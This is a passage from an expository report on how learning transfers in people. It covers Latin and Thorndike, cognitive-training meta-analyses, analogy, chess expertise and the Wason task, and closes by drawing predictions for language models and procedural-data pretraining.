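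Latin does help with some things. In 1914 A. S. Perkins tested the English spelling and vocabulary of pupils in their second year of Latin and pupils in their second year of a modern language. The Latin pupils, whose teachers had emphasised English words that come from Latin, averaged 61%, and the others averaged 32%. But the test words included "benevolence" and "valedictory", which are easier for anyone who knows their Latin roots. Perkins also gave no test at the start, so part of the gap may have existed already. The rest fits the theory of identical elements, since the pupils mainly carried over knowledge of words.

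According to Time's *Big Chief's GG*, Thorndike's findings hastened the removal of Latin and Greek from schools. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have since tested far transfer with better comparison groups.

### A principle that carries over

The psychologist Charles Judd thought Thorndike had neglected what people can do with a general principle. In 1908 he described an experiment in which boys aged about 11 threw darts at an underwater target. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target isn't where it appears to be. One group learned the theory of refraction, which explains this, and the other had only practice.

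With the target under 12 inches of water, the two groups did about equally well, because all the boys still had to learn to throw the dart. Judd then reduced the depth to 4 inches. The boys who had only practised became confused and kept making large errors, while those who knew the theory adjusted quickly. Judd concluded that experience transfers when the learner generalises it, and that how a teacher presents a subject matters more than which subject it is.

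He didn't report how many boys took part or what they scored. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran a similar experiment with 90 older boys, using an air gun because it was easier to aim than a dart. The target appeared about 3.1 inches from its true position at a depth of 6 inches, but only about 1.0 inch away at a depth of 2 inches. A boy who kept his old correction after the depth changed would miss by about 2 inches, and he had to hit within 0.7 inches of the centre. A boy who had learned the theory would know that the correction he had practised at one depth had to change at another.

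One group of 30 boys received no explanation, a second read an account of refraction, and a third read the same account with an extra sentence saying that the displacement grows with depth. The groups needed an average of 9.1, 8.5 and 7.7 shots respectively to solve the problem at the first depth, and 6.0, 5.4 and 4.6 at the second. The explanation seems to have helped, especially with the extra sentence, but the only reasonably reliable difference was at the second depth, between the third group and the group given no explanation. Every group, even the one taught no theory, improved by about three shots from the first depth to the second, so Judd drew too sharp a contrast between theory and drill.

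M. C. Barlow came closer to testing reasoning itself in the 1930s. He gave 38 pupils in the seventh and eighth grades two weeks of lessons in analysing problems, drawing general conclusions from cases and applying them to new ones. On a test about fables, their average rose from 3.3 correct answers to 5.4, while 38 untaught pupils stayed at about 3.1. The gain was large, but some of the lessons analysed people's behaviour, as fables do. A year later, Barlow retested 25 of the taught pupils and 27 of the others, who averaged 5.7 and 5.8. The lessons may only have sped up progress that the untaught pupils made anyway.

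### What counts as an element?

Thorndike could accept Judd's result without giving up his theory, since he already counted general principles as elements. But this flexibility is the theory's main weakness. A defender can always find something the two tasks share if training carries over, and can conclude that they shared too little if it doesn't. Thorndike and Woodworth explained Be.'s success with new shapes this way, identifying the shared habit after they had seen the scores. Thorndike defined identical elements as mental processes that involve the same action of brain cells, which nobody at the time could observe.

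Later psychologists had the same trouble with a card-sorting task. People who have learned to put dirty cards in one bin and clean cards in another sometimes find it easier to learn the reverse arrangement, even though every response is now the opposite. Followers of Thorndike explained this by dividing the task into recognising a card as dirty, which stays the same, and choosing a bin, which changes. That is plausible, but without a rule for dividing up tasks, a similar split could explain almost any result.

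In 1989 the psychologists Mark Singley and John Anderson offered such a rule. They described a skill as a set of production rules, each pairing a condition with an action. Someone editing text on a computer might use these two.

- If the goal is to correct a line, then find the line first and change it afterwards.
- If the goal is to delete the current line, then type "d".

Another editing program may need a different command for deletion, but the first rule still applies. A researcher can list the rules for both programs, count the ones they share, and predict, before any testing, how much learning a user will save. If the second program needs 50 rules of equal difficulty and the user already knows 40 of them, learning it should take about a fifth of the usual time.

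Singley and Anderson taught people to use several text editors and measured how long they took to learn each new one. Practice with one line editor, a program that changes text through typed commands, carried over almost completely to another, although many of the commands differed. It carried over less to an editor that displayed a full screen of text and let the user move around in it. The rules accounted for this pattern because the two line editors required nearly the same planning. A theory based on visible commands would have predicted much less transfer between them.

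Researchers using this method still have to judge how finely to divide a skill, and it is much easier to write out all the rules for editing a line than for assessing a legal argument. But the theory allows for general reasoning, in rules whose conditions mention no particular subject. A pupil could learn the rule "If the goal is to test a general claim, then look for a counterexample" in geometry and use it in law, though she would still have to know enough cases to find one.

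## How far does training transfer in people?

Psychologists still disagree about how often people carry a skill or a general rule into a new field, despite hundreds of experiments. In 1993 Douglas Detterman wrote that almost all reviewers agreed that little transfer occurs. Five years later Diane Halpern wrote that many studies had shown people learning critical thinking in ways that transfer to new settings.

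### What is carried over

Barnett and Ceci argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) that such disputes last because researchers compare very different things and call them all "transfer". Their scheme has three dimensions for what the learner carries over, in addition to the six differences in setting, such as field and time.

- **The learned skill** may be a fixed procedure, like borrowing in subtraction, or a general principle.
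- **The change in performance** may be greater speed, greater accuracy or a better approach to the problem.
- **The demands on memory** depend on how much help the learner gets. A learner may only have to carry out a method that someone else has named, or may have to realise unprompted that the method applies.

Suppose a student learns in a statistics class that small samples are unreliable. In the exam, she has to use this principle to criticise a survey of 12 people. A year later, a friend recommends a restaurant after eating there once. The same principle applies, but nobody has told her that this is a statistics problem. If she does well in the exam but believes her friend, a researcher who looks at the exam will correctly report transfer, and one who looks at the restaurant will correctly report none.

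Barnett and Ceci expect transfer to be most likely when a learner applies a deep general principle to a specific task, the two tasks have similar requirements, and the new task places little demand on memory. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* describes a programme designed to meet these conditions. The programme taught older people how attention and memory work, along with strategies for matching names to faces. They also became better at matching names to occupations. This is near transfer, since both tasks involve remembering names.

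Barnett and Ceci also concluded that looking for a single number for far transfer is a mistake, though other psychologists have since calculated one.

### How a meta-analysis works

The experiments in a meta-analysis may all use different tests, so researchers first convert the results to a common scale, often the effect size g. For an experiment with tests before and after training,

g = [(trained group's gain) − (control group's gain)] / SD × (1 − 3/(4N − 9)),

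where SD is the standard deviation of the scores before training, a measure of how widely people differ, and N is the number of participants. The last factor corrects a slight upward bias in small studies. If 20 trained people gain 6 points on an intelligence test, 20 others gain 3, and the standard deviation is 15, then g is 3/15 × 0.98, or about 0.2. The average trained person would then do better than about 58% of the control group, assuming the groups began level.

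The researchers then average the effects, giving more weight to precise studies, which are usually the large ones. The results of small experiments vary a great deal by chance. With 20 people in each group, training that does nothing can easily appear to help or harm by 0.3. Gobet and Sala illustrate this with 30 invented studies from a statistics textbook. A computer drew each study's result at random from a population in which job satisfaction and commitment to an employer had a correlation of 0.33, and it assigned the organisations' sizes at random too. The correlations in the studies still ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and the link seemed much more reliable in large organisations than in small ones. A reader who didn't know the data were random could easily invent a theory to explain the difference.

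Meta-analysts therefore estimate the true variance, written τ², which is how much the results vary beyond what chance would produce. If τ² is close to zero, chance probably explains the differences between results, however much they seem to conflict.

Averaging studies can't remove an error that most of them share. People who take a training course may try harder on the final test because they expect to do better, while a passive control group that does nothing doesn't expect this. To address this, an active control group does something equally engaging that lacks the ingredient under test. Publication bias is another shared error. If journals and researchers tend to drop small studies with dull results, the small studies that remain will report larger effects than the big ones. One correction is to plot each effect against its standard error, fit a line, and read off the effect expected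 from a study so large that its standard error is zero.

### Chess, music and working memory

In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) pooled earlier studies and found that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. This may only mean that able people take up chess. To find out whether this kind of training makes children more able, the two researchers combined experiments that taught chess or music, or trained working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time.

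The average effects of training on other abilities and on schoolwork were 0.34 for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory. But these figures depended heavily on the type of control group. The effect of music was 0.25 against passive groups and 0.03 against active ones. For working memory, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess study had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, though, by about 0.45 with either kind of control group.

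Two years later, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined 14 meta-analyses, which together covered 1,555 effects and 21,968 people. They added video games and "exergames", which mix mental tasks with physical exercise. This second-order meta-analysis tests whether the average effects for different programmes and age groups differ by more than chance. The table gives these averages.

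| Training and outcome | Groups of participants | All studies | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, on memory tasks (near) | 99 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working memory, on other abilities (far) | 119 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, on other abilities (far) | 233 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer remained after every correction and was largest in children without learning disabilities. But Sala and colleagues doubt that it reflects better memory. If memory had improved, reasoning should have improved too, because people with more working memory tend to reason better. The participants may just have become better at a certain kind of test.

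The estimate for far transfer is exactly zero partly because of the method. When the correction for publication bias gave no clear sign of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose whichever estimate was closest to zero. But that choice made little difference, because the uncorrected estimate with active controls is only 0.04, or about half a point on an IQ scale.

Sala and colleagues also answer Barnett and Ceci's objection to a single number. If only some of these programmes produced far transfer, their averages should differ by more than chance, and they didn't. One number therefore seems to be a fair summary of this group of programmes. Sala and colleagues went on to call the lack of generalisation "an invariant of human cognition", which goes well beyond their evidence. The programmes mostly exercise an ability in the hope that it will grow, rather than teaching a principle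 and showing people how to use it elsewhere. The analysis also used only tests taken immediately after training, so, like Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, it can't show whether trained people would learn a new subject faster.

### A field in search of a phenomenon

Forty-eight cognitive training researchers published recommendations for better experiments in 2019 and called for more funding. They argued that each programme is different and will have different effects, so it makes little sense to judge them as a group. Gobet and Sala replied that this claim should be tested rather than assumed, and that the lack of true variance in effects counts against it.

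They also traced some of the most encouraging results to particular laboratories. A team in Padua had repeatedly found medium to large benefits from one working-memory programme for older people. The team's control groups had often spent the time filling in questionnaires about their lives, which was unlikely to make them expect their memory to improve. When other researchers compared the same programme with a demanding visual search task, they found no far transfer.

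Some defenders suggest that training helps certain people even if the average effect is zero. Gobet and Sala answer that other people would then have to be getting worse, and that there is no reason to think mental exercise damages the mind. Their argument holds only if the average is exactly zero. If one trainee in ten gained 0.4 and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.04, which is what Sala and colleagues found before they corrected for publication bias. So the evidence rules out a large benefit for most people but not a moderate benefit for a few. Defenders would still have to identify those few in advance and show that they gain more than similar people in a control group.

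Researchers disagree about the value of active control groups. Jacky Au and colleagues concluded in 2020 that using an active rather than a passive group makes no meaningful difference. Gobet and Sala object that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed far transfer with near transfer, on which expectations seem to have little effect. They concede that expectations don't inflate the results of every programme, and they found no sign of such inflation for video games.

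### Is music an exception?

In 2020 Sala and Gobet published a larger meta-analysis of music lessons, with 254 effects from 54 studies of children aged 3 to 16. The average effect was 0.18, but it fell to 0.06 in studies with active control groups. They concluded that optimism about the benefits of music lessons was unjustified.

Bigand and Tillmann (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Near and far transfer* and objected to some of those control groups. In several studies, the control children had practised recognising speech sounds before the researchers tested both groups on them. The music pupils therefore had to show far transfer, while the control children needed only near transfer. If the two groups gain equally, the calculated effect of music is zero, even though music may have helped as much as direct practice.

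Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 effects in which the control group had trained on something very close to the test. They then removed studies that hadn't tested the children beforehand and seven results that influenced the average unusually strongly. The remaining 190 effects averaged 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.33. Two other recent meta-analyses had found averages of 0.26 and 0.28.

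The objection is a good one, but 0.23 is an average over studies with active and passive control groups, so expectations may still inflate it. Bigand and Tillmann found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of study, but that doesn't show that their results are the same. The 21 effects they removed averaged about −0.13. If every effect had equal weight, removing them would raise the average for active control groups from 0.06 to only about 0.10. This calculation is rough because the real analysis weights the effects unequally, but it suggests that unfair comparisons explain only part of the gap between active and passive groups.

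Bigand and Tillmann also infer from the removed effects that music training can improve scores on language tests about as much as language training does. These effects come from only eight studies, and the confidence interval runs from −0.35 to 0.10, so language training could still be clearly better. Music training may have a small effect on other abilities, but we need new experiments with fair active controls to settle whether it does.

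### Teaching a statistical rule

The psychologist Richard Nisbett and several colleagues taught people a general rule, rather than giving them mental exercise, and tested whether they used it. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (1986), Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Nisbett chose the law of large numbers, the rule that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. In one of their problems, a traveller has a superb first meal at a restaurant and is disappointed when they go back. Many people suggest that the chef has changed or that expectations were too high. A statistical answer is that one meal is a small sample, and that a superb meal is probably better than the restaurant's average.

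In one experiment, 347 people answered 18 problems about everyday life. Beforehand, some had read an explanation of the rule and watched a demonstration of sampling, some had studied worked examples, some had done both, and the rest had received no training. The untrained group gave statistical answers 42% of the time, compared with 56% for those who had learned the rule, 54% for those who had studied the examples and 64% for those who had done both. In another experiment, people who studied examples of only one type of problem improved just as much on the other types.

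These people might have guessed that the researchers wanted statistical answers. To avoid this, Fong and colleagues telephoned students from a statistics course and pretended to be conducting a survey about sport. They asked, among other things, why baseball's best new player usually does worse the following year. At the start of the course, 16% mentioned chance or sample size, and by the end 37% did, which was still a minority. The students had to recall the rule in a new setting with no hint that it was relevant, so this was far transfer on several of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions.

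In 1991 Fong and Nisbett tested how long such training lasts. They taught people the rule with examples from either sport or ability testing. Immediately afterwards, people did equally well in both fields. Two weeks later they did better in the field they had trained in, but still outperformed untrained people in the other. They had evidently learned something general as well as something tied to the examples.

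Teaching people an explicit rule isn't always enough. In another study from 1986, Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver tested students before and after a one-semester logic course. The students had to decide which of four cards they needed to turn over to check a rule of the form "if p, then q", and they improved by only about 3%. Cheng and colleagues thought people don't naturally reason with the abstract rules of logic, but do have general rules for particular kinds of situation, such as needing permission to do something. On this view, the law of large numbers was easy to teach because people already had a rough version of it.

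### One story, with and without a hint

Studies of analogy show more exactly where transfer fails. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle in which a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays will leave the tumour intact. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one person in ten thinks of this.

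*Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, a review of research on transfer, describes an experiment in which some participants first memorised three stories, two of them irrelevant. In the third, a general wants to capture a fortress. Roads lead to it from every side, but each is mined, and a large force would set off the mines. The general sends a small group along each road, and they meet at the fortress. Without a hint, 20% of participants then solved the medical problem. When the experimenters suggested that one of the stories might help, 92% did. A more recent replication, reported in Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that people did significantly better with a hint.

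The hint contained no information about rays or tumours and didn't specify which story to use. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, divides transfer into recognising that earlier knowledge is relevant, recalling it accurately and applying it. Most of Gick and Holyoak's participants could recall and apply the story, since they solved the problem as soon as someone told them to look back, but they hadn't recognised that it was relevant.

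People recognise an analogy more often if they have compared two examples. In later experiments (1983), Gick and Holyoak gave some people two stories with the same solution in different settings and asked them to describe the similarities. This more than doubled the share who solved the medical problem without a hint. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer. Comparison also helps outside puzzles. Business students who compared two cases of a negotiating strategy were more than twice as likely to use it in a later negotiation as students who described the cases separately.

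How well people compare the stories seems to matter a great deal. Of the people whose descriptions clearly stated the general idea of small forces converging, 91% solved the medical problem without a hint, compared with 40% of those who partly stated it and 30% of those who barely did. People weren't assigned to write good descriptions, though, so some of this gap may reflect ability. Gick and Holyoak provide better evidence in another part of the same work. When they added a statement of the principle to the two stories, people wrote better descriptions and solved the problem more often. The principle alone helped less than the stories did.

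### Years of schooling

School is a much longer intervention than any laboratory course. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 142 estimates of the effect from 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people. They included only studies that addressed the fact that people who stay longer at school tend to have been more able already.

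1. Some studies compared people who had similar test scores in childhood but then spent different amounts of time in education. Each extra year was worth about 1.2 IQ points.
2. Others used changes in the law. When a government raises the school-leaving age, some people stay on who would otherwise have left. Here a year was worth about 2.1 points.
3. The rest used cut-off dates. A child born just before the date starts school a year earlier than a child born just after it, although they are almost the same age. This method gave about 5.2 points a year.

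These gains are between 0.08 and 0.35 standard deviations a year, so even the smallest is twice the effect of cognitive training with active controls. The methods have different weaknesses. Childhood scores don't capture everything that leads someone to stay in education, and the cut-off studies mostly concern young children, who may gain more from a year of school than teenagers do. But such different errors are unlikely to have all produced an apparent benefit.

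It is less clear what improved. An intelligence test may include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach directly. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined this in 2015 with 1,091 Scottish people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took further tests at about 70. Those with more schooling did better at 70 than their childhood scores predicted. However, the data fitted best if schooling had improved particular skills directly rather than a general ability behind all of them. Sala and colleagues therefore treat schooling as support for their view, arguing that a few weeks of training can hardly do what years of school do only modestly. That is a fair argument against brain-training games, but a collection of particular skills can still be very useful if each applies in many fields.

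### Time, rules and examples

Length of training doesn't explain why some training transferred and some didn't. A short session on the law of large numbers changed how people thought about restaurants, while months of music lessons had little or no effect on other abilities. In the music studies, Sala and Gobet found no significant relation between length of training and benefit.

The best evidence on this comes from a 1988 study of graduate students by Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Nisbett. They tested students of psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the start of their courses and after two years. The questions covered statistics, study design and "if–then" reasoning, and many were set in everyday situations. The psychology students improved by about 70% on statistics and study design, and the medical students also improved substantially. The law, psychology and medical students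 all improved on "if–then" reasoning. The chemistry students didn't improve on any of these. Chemistry is hardly less demanding than psychology, but it gives students less practice with messy evidence about people, where they have to consider chance and rival explanations.

What the students studied therefore mattered more than how long or hard they worked, as Thorndike would have expected. The successful courses taught a method that the later task needed and that was general enough to be useful in many places. Such a method is an identical element in the broad sense that Thorndike allowed. The unsuccessful programmes relied on exercise to strengthen a general mental power, as formal discipline did.

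When a course teaches a method, examples and comparison clearly improve transfer, and a cue can improve it even more. This is mildly encouraging for a plan like Drexler's, because people who supply a reasoner with the facts for a task could also tell it which method to try. The reasoner would then need less skill at recognising when a method applies.

But the people in all of these experiments already knew a lot about the world. Fong's participants had eaten in restaurants, and Gick and Holyoak's knew what an army was and why a general would divide one. When examples helped, it was partly because they connected a new rule to things people already understood. A learner that knew only abstract symbols might be able to state the rule more easily but have much more trouble using it.

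## How much of expert thinking is knowledge, and does this bear on AI?

Many psychologists think that experts reason well mainly because they know a lot about their field and have organised that knowledge so that they can quickly recall what is relevant. If so, an AI system without such knowledge may reason like a beginner. The best-known evidence comes from chess, which involves almost no world knowledge. A player can learn the rules in an afternoon, and everything else about the game follows from them.

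### What a chess master sees

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot looked for differences in how chess masters and weaker players think. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, but better ones. They could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for a few seconds.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a position from a real game, with about 25 pieces, for five seconds. On average, the master placed 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three players placed only two or three correctly, and the master did slightly worse than the beginner. The master's memory was therefore no better in general.

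Chase and Simon explained the difference by "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as single items. If short-term memory holds about five items and each chunk contains four or five pieces, a master can remember 20 pieces or more. A common estimate is that masters know about 50,000 chunks. Masters don't just remember whole games. In a further test with nine positions, the master recognised four, and placed 83% of the pieces correctly on those and 79% on the rest.

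Three players is a very small sample, and later work corrected the result for random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* and found that the strongest players remembered random boards better than the weakest in 12 of them. The advantage was small, at about one extra piece for every 400 rating points, compared with about five on real positions. (A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them.) Gobet and Simon attribute the advantage to masters knowing so many chunks that a few turn up on a random board by chance. Their computer simulation, which learned chunks from real games, also remembered random boards better as it learned more. The correction therefore fits the theory of chunks quite well.

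De Groot's findings suggest that remembering a chess board and choosing a good move, though different tasks, both depend on seeing familiar patterns. Sala (2017) argues in *Once Upon a Time There Was Far Transfer* that expert performance relies heavily on such perceptual information, which hardly transfers from one field to another.

Chess patterns are what this report calls derivable knowledge, because the rules imply which patterns are strong. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human player by starting from the rules and playing against itself. It had to learn the patterns from these games, because a player who knows only the rules plays poorly. A reasoner that knows nothing about the world may therefore still need a large store of derivable knowledge to reason well in a reasonable time.

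### Four cards

Content can also affect reasoning when the logic stays the same. The standard demonstration is Peter Wason's selection task from the 1960s, a version of which Cheng and colleagues gave to their logic students. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must someone turn over to find out whether every card with a D has a 3 on its other side?

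- D, because the number on the back might not be 3.
- Not K, because the rule only concerns cards with a D.
- Not 3, because the rule allows any letter on the back.
- 7, because a D on the back would break the rule.

Most people choose D and 3, or D alone. In four early experiments, only 5 of 128 students chose D and 7.

Wason and Shapiro (1971), in *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem*, gave 16 students a version about travel. The rule was "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car", and the cards showed Manchester, Leeds, car and train. Ten students correctly chose Manchester and train, while only 2 of 16 others solved the version with letters and numbers.

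Wason and Shapiro also had 24 students practice the logic. The students went through 24 cards, working out which would make a rule true or false, and were told when they made certain mistakes. Seven then solved the selection task, and eight solved it with a new rule, so the benefit carried over. Wason and Shapiro considered this practice fairly ineffective, but 7 in 24 is much better than 5 in 128. The comparison is rough because these were different groups of students.

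According to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, Richard Griggs and James Cox failed to reproduce the benefit of framing the problem around travel with American students in 1982. They had more success when they asked people to imagine being police officers looking for under-age drinkers in a bar. Nautilus reports that 75% solved this version by checking the beer drinker and the person below the legal age.

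Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments. The correct choice made up 19% of the four most commonly reported answers for abstract rules, 29% for everyday rules and 64% for rules about what people may or must do. The jump to 64% is hard to interpret because the question changes too. In the bar version, people accept the rule and look for someone breaking it, whereas with letters and numbers they have to find out whether the rule is true. The everyday versions mostly keep the original question, and they raise the correct share by only ten percentage points. Familiar content seems to help, but much of the jump to 64% may come from asking people to do something they already do in daily life.

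### Can anyone teach critical thinking by itself?

In 2007 the psychologist Daniel Willingham used findings like these to argue that schools can't teach critical thinking apart from subject matter. He said that, unlike riding a bicycle, it isn't a skill a person can use anywhere once they have learned it. A pupil can learn the maxim "look at both sides of an issue", but can't follow it without knowing what the sides are. He also thought people notice a problem's surface, such as its characters and setting, and miss the deep structure that determines how to solve it.

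One of his examples is a puzzle about a school band with between 45 and 200 members. When they march in rows of 12, 8 or 3, one person is left over, but in rows of 5, no one is. Since the least common multiple of 12, 8 and 3 is 24, the number must be one more than a multiple of 24, and 145 is the only such number in the range divisible by 5. People in the experiment had already read a worked solution to a garden-planting problem that used the same method. Only 19% solved the band problem, and telling them that it resembled the garden problem raised this to just 35%. Gick and Holyoak's hint about the general and the fortress had helped far more.

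Familiarity can make a problem's deep structure easier to see. Willingham describes a puzzle in which a treasure hunter with a torch and a bag has to avoid getting lost in a cave near a beach. The answer is to leave a trail of sand. About 75% of American students thought of this, compared with 25% of Chinese students, probably because most of the Americans grew up with the story of Hansel and Gretel. The pattern reversed for a puzzle based on a Chinese folk tale.

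Willingham's argument combines two claims. The first is that people need to know something about a subject before they can think critically about it. This is surely right, but it is no great obstacle to Drexler's plan, in which people supply the facts. The second is that nobody can learn a method of reasoning without also learning facts about the world. This would be a much bigger obstacle, but Willingham's examples don't show it. The people who failed the band problem knew what a band was but lacked practice with the mathematics.

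Fong and colleagues' success in teaching the law of large numbers also suggests that Willingham's conclusion was too strong. He later took a milder view in *How to teach critical thinking* (2019), where he says there is plenty of evidence for teaching critical thinking explicitly, but mixed evidence on whether it transfers from one problem to another.

### Who learns fastest?

How fast people acquire expertise seems to depend partly on general ability, which suggests that expertise is more than accumulated knowledge. *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 36 adults who had never programmed were taught Python over ten 45-minute sessions. The fastest learner went through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. Learning speed had a correlation of 0.66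 with scores on a test of general ability that involved completing visual patterns. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8, but even 0.4 would be substantial.

The link with chess skill is weaker. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between skill and fluid reasoning, with 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. These figures are approximate because the team adjusted its statistics in a 2018 correction. The correlation may be lower among ranked players because knowledge gradually replaces ability as players improve, or because ranked players are too similar for differences in ability to show. *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development* (Vaci, Edelsbrunner and Stern, 2019) is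 a better test because it followed players through their careers. More intelligent players gained more skill from the same amount of practice and reached a higher peak.

Cognitive ability also predicts job performance, though less well than psychologists long believed. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* puts the correlation at 0.22, based on 153 samples from this century. An influential older estimate was 0.51.

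Some research on students seems to contradict the idea that able people learn faster. In 2023 Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 users of educational software. They estimated that a student a quarter of the way up the range of prior knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% accuracy on a typical skill, while one three-quarters of the way up needed about 4. Differences in learning rate only changed the number from 8 to 7. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) similarly reports that less prepared chemistry students improved at nearly the same rate as better prepared ones.

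But the estimate of learning rates is fragile. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed nearly all of Koedinger's data using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. The estimated variation in learning rates typically more than doubled, while the variation in starting knowledge hardly changed. Koedinger's measure also counts attempts, not minutes, so a student who takes twice as long over each attempt can appear to learn just as fast.

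Prior knowledge matters a great deal, but general ability probably helps people acquire more of it. Something like Drexler's minimal learner therefore remains possible.

### From people to neural networks

Human training studies may be a poor guide to AI because adults begin them with abilities that evolution and years of schooling have already formed, and a few weeks of memory exercises may add little. A language model begins pretraining with random weights, so training forms the whole system. Fine-tuning is more like adult education because it adds a little to a system that can already do a lot. The human results should therefore be a better guide to fine-tuning than to pretraining.

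Models can also practise far more than people. Wason and Shapiro's students worked through 24 cards, while a computer can generate millions of logic problems with different rules, symbols and lengths. Variety may matter more than quantity. Someone who practises a single puzzle can improve by learning a trick that works only for that puzzle. If the puzzles keep changing, those tricks stop working and a general method becomes more useful. Gick and Holyoak saw a benefit from only two different stories. But even a million generated problems may share a hidden pattern, and a model can learn to exploit that pattern instead of learning the method.

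The limits of human memory may not apply to AI models. Chess masters need chunks, or familiar patterns of pieces, partly because they can keep only a few items in mind, whereas a model can have a full description of the board in its prompt. But players also use these patterns to decide which moves to consider, and any reasoner needs some way of deciding this. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 810,000 possible sequences of four moves and 729 million of six. Computers can examine far more sequences than people can, but they can't examine all of them as the sequences get longer.

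Researchers can also control how a model is trained. Thorndike couldn't assign pupils to Latin at random, and psychologists can't give the same child two different educations and compare the results. Developers can do this with a model by training one copy on logic and another on something else. When such experiments disagree with analogies to people, the experiments should therefore count for more. They are expensive to run on the largest models, though, and results from a small model may not hold for a large one.

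We also have good reason to expect similar results in people and models, because both learn what the practised tasks reward. A model's training favours methods that work on other tasks only if the training tasks require them. Likewise, people who practise memory tasks seem to get better at memory tasks in particular.

Familiar content affects how both people and language models reason. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that models, like people, did better on Wason's task when its rules were realistic. The models that kept numbering Python lists from 0, against explicit instructions, made a related mistake by following what was familiar. The causes may differ between people and models, since a model might have read many discussions of under-age drinking and of Wason's task itself, but in both the skill is partly tied to the material.

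### What this predicts for machines

The human evidence supports several predictions about language models that experiments could prove wrong.

1. Training on one kind of problem will help most with problems that need the same steps, even if their subjects differ. Equal gains on problems that share no steps would count against this, and would be a point in favour of formal discipline.
2. For the same number of examples, training on many kinds of problem will transfer further than training on one kind.
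3. A model will reason better about familiar things than about invented ones, even when the prompt contains every fact it needs. Training on abstract problems should reduce this gap.
4. Telling a model which method to use will help a lot if it has practised that method and much less if it has only read a description of it.
5. Facts in a prompt will be less useful than the same facts after long practice, especially where an expert would recognise a pattern at a glance. A model with a chess manual in its prompt should play worse than one that has trained on the same material.

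We can't predict from the human evidence how large any of these effects will be. It also can't show whether a system could learn to reason from data that contains no facts about the world, because everyone in these experiments had been learning about the world since birth.

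## Can a model learn to reason from data without facts?

Several research groups now start by training language models on procedural data, which consists of fact-free sequences produced by a simple algorithm. They then train the same models on ordinary text and compare them with models trained only on the text. If reasoning can develop without world knowledge, the early training should give the models some useful skill.

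### Brackets, lists and piles

One of the simplest kinds of procedural data is a string of balanced brackets:

( [ { } ] )

The model reads the symbols from left to right and predicts each next one. After "( [ {", the next symbol may open another bracket, but if it closes one, it has to close the curly one. After "( [ { }", a closing symbol has to match the square bracket, the latest one still open. The model therefore has to keep track of open brackets and look back past completed pairs to find the right partner, which may be a hundred symbols away.

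*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared brackets with several other kinds of procedural data. In some tasks, the model has to copy, reverse or sort a list, or remove repeats, so that "1 2 2" becomes "1 2". In the "stack" task, numbers go onto a pile and the letter P takes the top one off, so "1 2 3 P" leaves 2 on top of 1. Other data came from a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule.

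They trained very small networks on one kind of data, then fine-tuned them on a task that tests a single skill. In the recall task, a network is given 30 pairs of symbols, then the first symbol of one pair, and must produce its partner. Networks without procedural training reached about 10% after fine-tuning, while those trained on nested brackets reached 98%. The table gives average accuracy on four tasks, in per cent. In reversed addition, the digits are written in reverse order, so carrying goes in the direction of reading.

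| Training before fine-tuning | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 59 | 76 | 83 |
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98 | 53 | 36 | 56 |
| Nested brackets, 16 types | 97 | 88 | 84 | 96 |
| Stack | 55 | 62 | 35 | 21 |
| Removing repeats | 19 | 53 | 45 | 94 |
| Cellular automaton | 11 | 70 | 91 | 77 |

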